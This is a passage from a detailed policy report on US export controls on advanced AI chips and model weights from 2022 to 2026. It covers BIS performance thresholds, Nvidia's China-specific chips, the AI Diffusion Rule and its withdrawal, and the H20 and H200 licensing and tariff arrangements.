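| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

### The rule of October 2023

A year after the first rule, BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its answer, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to drop the interconnect test. The A800's score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 was now enough to control it, whatever the speed of its link. (BIS's reply to one public comment says it kept the test, but the binding text of 3A090 does not contain it, and The National Law Review told readers plainly that it was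 gone.)

BIS also clarified how to measure a chip's speed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation". That rule also used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, which caused trouble for chips that multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits. The new TPP formula counts multiply-accumulate operations and uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

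Removing the interconnect test was enough to catch the A800 and H800. BIS added the density test to head off the next workaround, many small chips in place of a few big ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The revised entry had two tiers:

- **Upper tier (3A090.a):** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
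- **Lower tier (3A090.b):** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

If Nvidia had cut the A800 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but also half the silicon, 413 square millimeters. The density would still be 2,496 ÷ 413 = 6.04, so each half would stay in the upper tier. A third of the design, with a TPP of 1,664, would also be controlled. A quarter, with a TPP of 1,248, would fall outside the controls, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them all.

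Without the interconnect test, BIS needed another way to spare gaming cards. It exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were not designed or marketed for data centers. Sellers could export faster gaming chips and lower-tier data-center chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was just above the 4,800 TPP limit, and the company soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that was below it.

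The rule also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country wherever they operated. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. BIS would presume approval for most other buyers in the newly covered countries outside D:5. It also asked cloud providers how it might regulate rented computing, but did not issue a rule on that until November 2026.

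BIS now described the danger largely in terms of frontier AI, saying the additional chips could train models useful for unmanned combat systems, target recognition and cyberattacks. The military purpose was the same as in 2022, but BIS was now trying to prevent the training of models, a step before the building of weapons.

BIS set most of the rule to take effect on November 17, 2023, 30 days after its release. It had defended the lack of notice in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. BIS evidently thought even 30 days was too long for the most powerful chips. Nvidia told investors that on October 23 the government had made the requirement effective immediately for several of its products, including the A800 and H800.

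### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had to stay below both the TPP and density thresholds. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with most of the computing power removed. Its TPP is 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

The density test made chips below 2,400 TPP an expensive way to supply computing. A chip that approaches 2,400 TPP with a density below 3.2 needs at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimeters of silicon. The H20 uses slightly more than that to deliver 15% of the H100's TPP.

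But the new rule did not limit the link or the memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced in the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. The H20 also had faster memory than the original H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. The H20 was therefore much worse for training large models, but well suited to running finished ones.

### Trusted data centers and high-bandwidth memory

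The 2023 expansion meant that data centers in the Gulf and Central Asia needed licenses for chips that the US government was often willing to let them have. In September 2024 BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries. The program gives standing approval to foreign buyers that BIS has vetted, so they can avoid applying for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose their customers and security arrangements and accept inspections.

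In December 2024 BIS again targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090. An AI processor needs several stacks of this memory, so a Chinese company that could manufacture processors would still have to find a memory supplier. The control covered stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every stack then in production. The law firm Thompson Hine explained that the control also covered foreign-made memory under a foreign direct product rule. This mattered because the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. The control did not apply separately to memory built into a processor, so Nvidia could keep shipping the H20.

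The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, and added 140 parties to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS said it wanted to counter China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. It also cited further dangers of frontier AI, saying that large models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

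### Japan and the Netherlands

Controls on chipmaking equipment depend on allies more than controls on AI chips do. Nvidia and AMD are American, but some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. If American manufacturers alone stopped selling, Chinese factories could buy from Dutch and Japanese competitors.

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone, then reached an unpublished understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin layer of water. The Dutch government had never licensed exports to China of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.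 Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule named China.

The American and Dutch rules still did not match. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese plants if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing those models in September 2024.

BIS used the December 2024 package to press for more alignment. It found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign equipment made with US technology, or containing chips made with it, and wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover such sales. One covers sales to certain destinations, and the other covers sales involving listed companies that take part in advanced chipmaking. BIS told sellers to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the second rule might apply. Nearly all modern chipmaking equipment contains chips, so this was a very broad claim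 of jurisdiction.

BIS largely exempted exports from listed allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, and its destination rule also exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), by the consultancy The Asia Group, described such rules as forcing other nations into "de facto compliance". An ally could write its own controls or leave its companies to apply for US licenses.

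### The factory rule of January 2025

The thresholds also depended on the manufacturer knowing how fast a chip was. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know, and its contract may forbid it to examine the customer's design closely. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had cut off a Chinese customer, Sophgo, whose order matched that silicon. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

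In 2023, BIS tried to help factories by telling them to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But in the January 2025 rule, it acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits, and that customers could divide a product to hide what it was. For example, a customer could order pieces of silicon with 26 billion transistors each and say they were for network equipment. Another company could then package two of them together into a processor with 52 billion, and the factory would never have seen anything above the warning level.

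Under the new rule, a factory had to presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced technology was a data-center chip in the upper tier of 3A090. It could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer was trusted. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. It also provisionally accepted designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries if the factory reported on their orders.
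2. The factory packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies gave the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule narrowed the second and third routes for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies were based.

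This approach gave factories a number they could check, because they can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of its silicon by the number of transistors their process fits into each square millimeter. But transistor count is only a rough guide to AI performance, so the rule also covered large chips made for other purposes and depended on lists of trusted companies to let them through. BIS issued the rule days after the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt with where finished chips could go.

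### A flaw, or how technical controls work?

BIS set or revised its limits in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and companies looked for what the limits still allowed. At least some of this was compliance, since Nvidia sold the A800 and H20 openly and an exporter who stays below a published limit is obeying it. ECRA also calls for controls that are no broader than security requires and that companies can understand. A vaguer rule, covering any chip "useful for frontier AI", would have given Nvidia no specific limit to design to, but it would have left sellers and factories unsure which chips it covered, and companies had already found the word "operation" too vague.

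It is better to judge a threshold by how much useful performance a designer has to give up to get below it. By this standard, the October 2022 rule had a design flaw. It covered only chips that met both its computing-speed and link-speed tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing whichever test required the smaller loss of performance. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and kept its full computing speed, and the H800's computing speed was three times the limit. BIS should probably have foreseen this, since its August letters combined the same two measures and Nvidia had already had six weeks to study them.

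With the H20, by contrast, Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's TPP. BIS had said it was revising the limits to control chips for training AI, and the 2023 rule did about what BIS intended for that purpose. But the purpose was too narrow, because running models became a larger part of AI computing and the rule did not limit a processor's memory bandwidth. Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that controls push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers. That would be a problem even if BIS had chosen perfect thresholds.

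Fixed limits also become stricter as ordinary products get faster. BIS wrote the 2023 exemption partly to keep 3A090 from covering more non-data-center chips over time, and its factory rule raised some transistor limits on a schedule. The main speed limit has no such schedule and is still 4,800, the figure BIS chose in October 2022, which the A100 slightly exceeded. To stop H20 sales in April 2025, the government sent Nvidia another letter instead of changing the thresholds.

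## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done, and how was it withdrawn?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy. BIS issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left it in the regulations until November 2026.

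### Three groups of countries

Since 2023, BIS had required licenses to send the most powerful chips to China and several dozen other countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended that requirement to every country for chips in the upper tier of 3A090. It also applied the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, so US controls would cover an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan even if it was going to Portugal. The framework eased the license requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

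The rule gave eighteen allies its easiest terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

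BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. A middle group had about 120 countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would have presumed approval for buyers in each of these countries until that country reached a cap, then refused further licenses.

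As under the earlier rules, the location of a buyer's headquarters also mattered, so a Swiss company's data center in Germany could not use the exception for allies.

### The caps in numbers of chips

BIS set the caps in TPP. The table converts them to chip counts using the TPP of an Nvidia H100 or H200 (15,832) and of the newer B200 (36,000).

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s or H200s | B200s |
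|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 |

The country cap would have applied to the three years as a whole. Chips that broke down or left the country would have stopped counting against it, and BIS could have raised it by up to 100% if the country's government gave Washington security assurances. Small orders would have needed no license, only a certificate from the buyer and notice to BIS, so a university could have bought several hundred H100s without using any of its country's cap.

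Large buyers were supposed to become approved operators under the validated end user program, which exempted them from the country caps. One of the two kinds of approval, for national operators, gave each operator its own allowance in every country where BIS approved it, and several could work in the same country. BIS set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The 2027 figure therefore implies that BIS expected a frontier training run to need roughly 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2026.

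A universal operator, which had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, could build in most of the world under a single approval. It could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in India.

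A separate manufacturing exception let private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips in order to develop, produce or store them. A server factory in Mexico could import processors without a license, but it could not train a model on them.

### What approved operators had to do

Operators had to meet the security standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and have an outside assessor certify this every year. BIS prohibited windows in the server rooms and required either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to screen staff for ties to the governments of arms-embargoed countries, account for their chips twice a year, and track each shipment from the supplier to the data center.

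They would also have needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by the new weight control outside the United States and the allied countries, or to train one for a company based elsewhere. They could still have run finished models for customers in the middle group, and could have fine-tuned a controlled model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the computing used in its original training.

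BIS also tried to make weights hard to steal over a network. If a connection was fast enough to leak a whole model within six months, the operator would have had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, so the requirement would have applied to any connection that could send out more than about 127,000 bytes per second. An ordinary home internet line is many times faster.

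### Entry 4E091

BIS put the weights of frontier models on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training them took 10^26 or more mathematical operations. All the other chip controls regulate hardware or the equipment, software and know-how for making it.

For a simple model, BIS estimated that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when training adjusts the weight. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

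BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting training between two models. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a closed model, has it generate a large private dataset, and uses another 4 × 10^25 to train a second model mainly on that data. Neither training run reaches 10^26. But BIS would add the first model's training to the second's if more than a tenth of the second model's training used such data. The total would then be at least 1.2 × 10^26, and BIS would control the second model.

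BIS would presume denial of any license to export controlled weights to countries outside the allied group. It reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could copy them indefinitely and remove the developer's safeguards. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover weights produced abroad with US-controlled chips, treating the data center as a factory, the chips as its essential equipment and the weights as its product.

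The exclusions were wide:

- **Open weights.** BIS did not control published models, because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open model above the threshold.
- **Closed models no better than open ones.** The threshold would rise with the computing needed to match the best published model, since nobody would bother to steal a weaker one.
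- **Use inside the United States.** A developer in California needed no license to train a model there, run it or sell access to it. American and allied companies could also share the weights with foreign employees without a license.
- **Access over a network.** Customers abroad could use a controlled model through an app or programming interface, since the weights stayed where they were.

American and allied companies could also store controlled weights in their own facilities in middle-group countries if they met the security conditions. For frontier developers in the United States, the control therefore affected only where they kept their models and how well they guarded them. It did not require safety tests or limit how capable a model could be.

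BIS acknowledged that training computation was only a proxy for what a model could do, and promised to consider better measures. It did not set the threshold below 10^26 operations because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and foreign developers had their own.

### The case for a worldwide rule

Under the earlier controls, BIS had assumed that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. Its new concern was large numbers of chips in countries that were not hostile. Someone might steal or misuse a frontier model trained on a big cluster in a middle-group country. BIS was also still concerned that Chinese companies would buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. Requiring a license for every country would also let BIS see where the chips were going.

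BIS argued that holding back the largest clusters and newest weights would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before it spread. This was closer to an AI safety argument than the military case for the 2022 rule had been. The argument also depended on a forecast that frontier training would keep needing far larger clusters, so that a country a year behind in chips would also be behind in models.

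Anthropic, which trains frontier models, supported the rule and asked BIS to lower the allowance for small orders. Nvidia and Oracle, two of the main opponents, sell chips or computing abroad. All three had a commercial interest in the outcome.

### The objections

Nvidia complained that the government had drafted the rule, more than 200 pages long, in secret and that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. The gaming complaint was mostly wrong, because BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers unless the buyer was in or from an arms-embargoed country. The secrecy complaint was fair, because BIS asked for public comments only after issuing the rule, though still four months before companies had to comply. The BIS (2025) docket lists 67 comments.

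Oracle predicted, based on a draft, that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. That could happen only if Chinese manufacturers had good chips to spare, and BIS had written its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment partly to prevent this. But Oracle's objection would grow stronger as Chinese chips improved, and BIS had fixed the country cap for three years.

The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. BIS had put ten of the EU's 27 members in the allied group and the other 17 in the middle group, although the EU is a single market. A French cloud company could still have built in Poland by becoming a universal operator, which answers some of the practical concern but doesn't explain why BIS treated Poland as riskier than Spain. BIS said it had chosen allies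 that guarded against diversion and had companies likely to use AI in the common interest, but it did not publish an assessment of each country.

Governments in the middle group, including Poland's, objected to their status. The caps also took no account of a country's size, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *The Parting Blow*, its guide to the rule. The same cap of 49,900 H100s would have allowed about one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. BIS could reply that the cap applied only to buyers not approved as operators, and that a single approved Indian company could have had 320,000 by 2027. However, national operators could qualify only if their government had an arrangement with Washington, so a country's access to large-scale AI would have depended on diplomacy.

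The Trump administration took up this last complaint in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" and would also have burdened American companies.

### From announcement to removal

BIS began running the system before the policy changed. It counted exports against the country caps from January 13, 2025, and posted a public tally. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dates the tally to February 10, three weeks after President Trump took office.

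On May 13, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to issue a regulation rescinding it and to replace it at some later point. The President arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, on a trip that produced chip agreements with Gulf governments. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might use new export restrictions as leverage in trade talks.

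BIS was slow to issue the promised regulation. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. BIS had planned, according to its published agenda, to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and substitute a more streamlined system. It then aimed to finish by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier, and missed that date too.

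BIS could have repealed the rule in May 2025 with a short notice that took effect on publication, because section 1762 of ECRA exempts it from public comment procedures. Instead, it chose to combine the repeal with new policy, which took another 18 months to settle.

### A rule in force that BIS would not enforce

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to review the announcement that BIS would not enforce the rule. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, a year after BIS had stopped treating it as binding.

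GAO also found that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for canceling them. One of the Commerce Department's two main counterarguments was that the announcement only started a process and was not a final action. GAO agreed about the planned repeal, but not about the order to stop enforcing, which was complete and applied to everyone.

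Commerce also said it was only using its discretion over enforcement, which agencies have because none can pursue every violation. GAO contrasted the policy with the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest kept building up, so only the timing of enforcement changed. BIS had set aside a whole system of licenses and reports indefinitely. Commerce weakened its own argument by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

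GAO probably had the better argument, but its decision changed little. The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing an agency's failure to follow it, and Congress could have canceled the policy only with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. BIS had not submitted its announcement to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision.

Exporters could still face charges later, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, as Pillsbury reminded its clients, and one administration's promise of leniency does not clearly bind the next. If a company shipped 5,000 H200s to an Indian firm in June 2025 without the license the rule required, prosecutors could charge it until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. The company could argue that it had relied on BIS's public statement, and a court might well agree. Another regulation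 forbids people to deal in goods they know were exported illegally, so the buyer and any repair company could be at risk too.

The announcement also left companies unsure what they were allowed to do. In 2025 a server factory in Vietnam needed a license for these chips under the older rules, but the Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception exempted it. If BIS was ignoring the whole rule, the exception presumably no longer applied, but it was still in the regulations. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that the older license requirements still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier. Morrison Foerster described uncertainty throughout this period about which parts of the rule remained valid.

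What exporters did is hard to know because a sale without a license leaves no licensing record. They probably followed the pre-2025 rules, since BIS was doing the same. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster told clients that the older controls on China, Russia and parts of the Middle East remained, and that new BIS guidance required more care about who would use a data center's computing. A year later Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking chip sales and transfers of model weights against the Diffusion Rule and to judge the risk for themselves, so cautious companies had to consider both that rule and the older controls.

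BIS ended the uncertainty on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that dealt with remote access. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 and several license exceptions, but Morrison Foerster points out that it kept two parts. One was the manufacturing exception, which spares factories in places such as Malaysia and Thailand from some of the license requirements BIS was adding there. The other was the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The Trump administration had rejected the Biden administration's worldwide caps, but it kept this claim of jurisdiction, which had made them possible. Before 2025, the foreign direct product rule generally did not cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, so BIS would have had trouble requiring a license for the sale.

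## How did licenses and bargains come to replace general rules?

In May 2025 the Trump administration promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, then took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, it decided who could have advanced chips mostly through letters, licenses and agreements with particular companies and governments. The license requirements changed little, but BIS's terms for granting a license changed several times and came to include payments, investments and concessions in trade talks.

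### The H20 letter and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Its stated reason was that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The letter covered any Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. It therefore restricted kinds of performance that the 2023 thresholds had left unlimited, but only for Nvidia. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its China chip, the MI308.

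Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and had to hold back another $2.5 billion. It had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had committed to buy.

On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses. BIS had not changed the thresholds or dropped the license requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Lutnick also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials could have made the same argument about the same chip in April.

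### A 15% share of revenue

BIS began issuing H20 licenses in August. President Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected "15% or more" but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned that such a demand could expose it to lawsuits.

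The Chinese government's actions left little revenue to share. On July 31 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. In August officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop production. Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth from August to October if the political problems were resolved, but it sold about $50 million worth. At 15%, the US government's share would be $7.5 million.

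### Chips for the Gulf

President Trump reached chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) during his trip to the Gulf in May 2025. Both countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so the agreements were mainly promises about how BIS would treat their applications. Nvidia said it would supply Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with 18,000 Blackwell chips, the first of several hundred thousand. The UAE planned a group of data centers in Abu Dhabi that would draw up to five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to Reuters, a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would have gone to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

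In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licenses. In November 2025 it authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At the B200's TPP of 36,000, each authorization comes to 1.26 billion TPP. That is 1.6 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a whole middle-group country import over three years, though G42 could also have sought a larger allowance under that rule as an approved operator.

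The Diffusion Rule had also made large purchases depend on diplomacy, but it stated the security standards and quantities publicly. The Gulf agreements made investment in the United States a condition, and the governments did not publish the full terms.

### The Affiliates Rule and the rare earth truce

BIS issued one broad new restriction in this period, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covered companies at least half owned by companies on the Entity List. It added little to the controls on AI chips, because BIS already required a license to send those chips to any company headquartered in China. It mattered more for chipmaking equipment and ordinary American goods, which a listed company could otherwise often buy through a subsidiary.

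On October 9, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. Chinese officials, who had evidently studied the American rules, claimed authority over foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and applied some restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on China's export-control lists. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year.

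The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The agency gave no reason for choosing two months, and said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule but would save them for later rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. As of early December 2026, BIS had neither repealed the rule nor brought it back, and the rule will apply again after January 10 unless BIS acts.

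### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling eight months earlier.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later, effective January 15, 2026. The rule kept the license requirement but offered case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, if the seller met certain conditions. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS justified the change by saying that sales to approved customers would strengthen national security.

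The first conditions protect American customers. The Federal Register text requires the seller to certify that its exports to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. On a strict reading, the second promise is very hard to make during a shortage, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related versions of one process and could often use the same capacity for either. Nvidia could make the promise honestly if it was selling chips from stock, or if a shortage of something else, such as memory, was already limiting Blackwell production.

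The 50% cap ties each model's exports to China and Macau to its American sales since it first went on the market. A chip that has sold well in the United States for two years therefore has a large allowance. A chip designed only for China has no American sales and so no allowance, which means Nvidia could not use this route for another special model like the A800.

Other conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no Entity List company is involved. It must also confirm that no such user will get remote access to the chips, and a buyer that rents out computing may not let such users access any algorithm trained on the chips. The seller must rely heavily on the buyer's own account for all of this, though BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods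 it considers appropriate.

The testing condition is easier to check. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale chooses a sample from each shipment and measures the chips' processing speed, memory and links. This would catch a seller who shipped something faster than the license allowed, but it cannot show where the chips will end up. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and can do so by letter. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

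BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s going to Hangzhou, but not for the same chips going to its data center in Singapore. On security grounds this looks backward, since American officials can probably inspect a building in Singapore more easily than one in Hangzhou. BIS may have wanted to keep Chinese companies from building up computing power abroad, but it did not explain the difference.

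BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. But in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned clients about the cost of collecting the information needed just to apply.

### How a tariff collects the 25%

The January rule does not mention a payment. President Trump imposed one separately, through a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that took effect the same day. His tariff proclamation defines these chips by two narrow categories. The first covers chips between 14,000 and 17,500 TPP with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200 (15,832 and 4,800). The second covers chips between 20,800 and 21,100 TPP with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits AMD's MI325X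 (20,919 and 6,000).

An import tariff can raise money from sales to China because chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that chips arriving for the test would presumably owe the tariff. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules that out. It also exempts chips imported for uses such as American data centers, research and repairs, so the tariff falls mostly on chips that will be re-exported.

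Suppose Nvidia imports 10,000 H200s for a Chinese customer at a customs value of $27,000 each. The shipment is worth $270 million, so the 25% tariff is $67.5 million. The President announced a 25% share of sales, but customs officials charge the duty on the value at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

### Can the government charge for a license?

Section 1756 of ECRA forbids charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The textile company Changji could find no such flat prohibition when it challenged its place on the Entity List. The government could defend the 15% arrangement by saying that the money was due on a sale, after BIS had finished considering the application, and that both companies had agreed to pay. But they agreed in order to get the licenses. If BIS would not have approved the sales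 without that promise, the payment was surely connected with its consideration of the applications. ECRA's catch-all provision would not help the government either, since it covers only actions that no other law prohibits. In August 2025, the White House press secretary told reporters that the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics.

A second objection comes from the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applies this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the shipper used the harbor. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. The administration could have made a good argument that an H20 shipped from Taiwan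 to China is not exported from any state. Even so, the executive needs a law from Congress to impose a tax, and the administration never identified one for the 15% share.

The tariff avoids most of these problems. The President imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees on imports. An importer owes the tariff whether or not BIS grants a license, so it is harder to describe as a license fee. White House officials had said in December that they would collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan.

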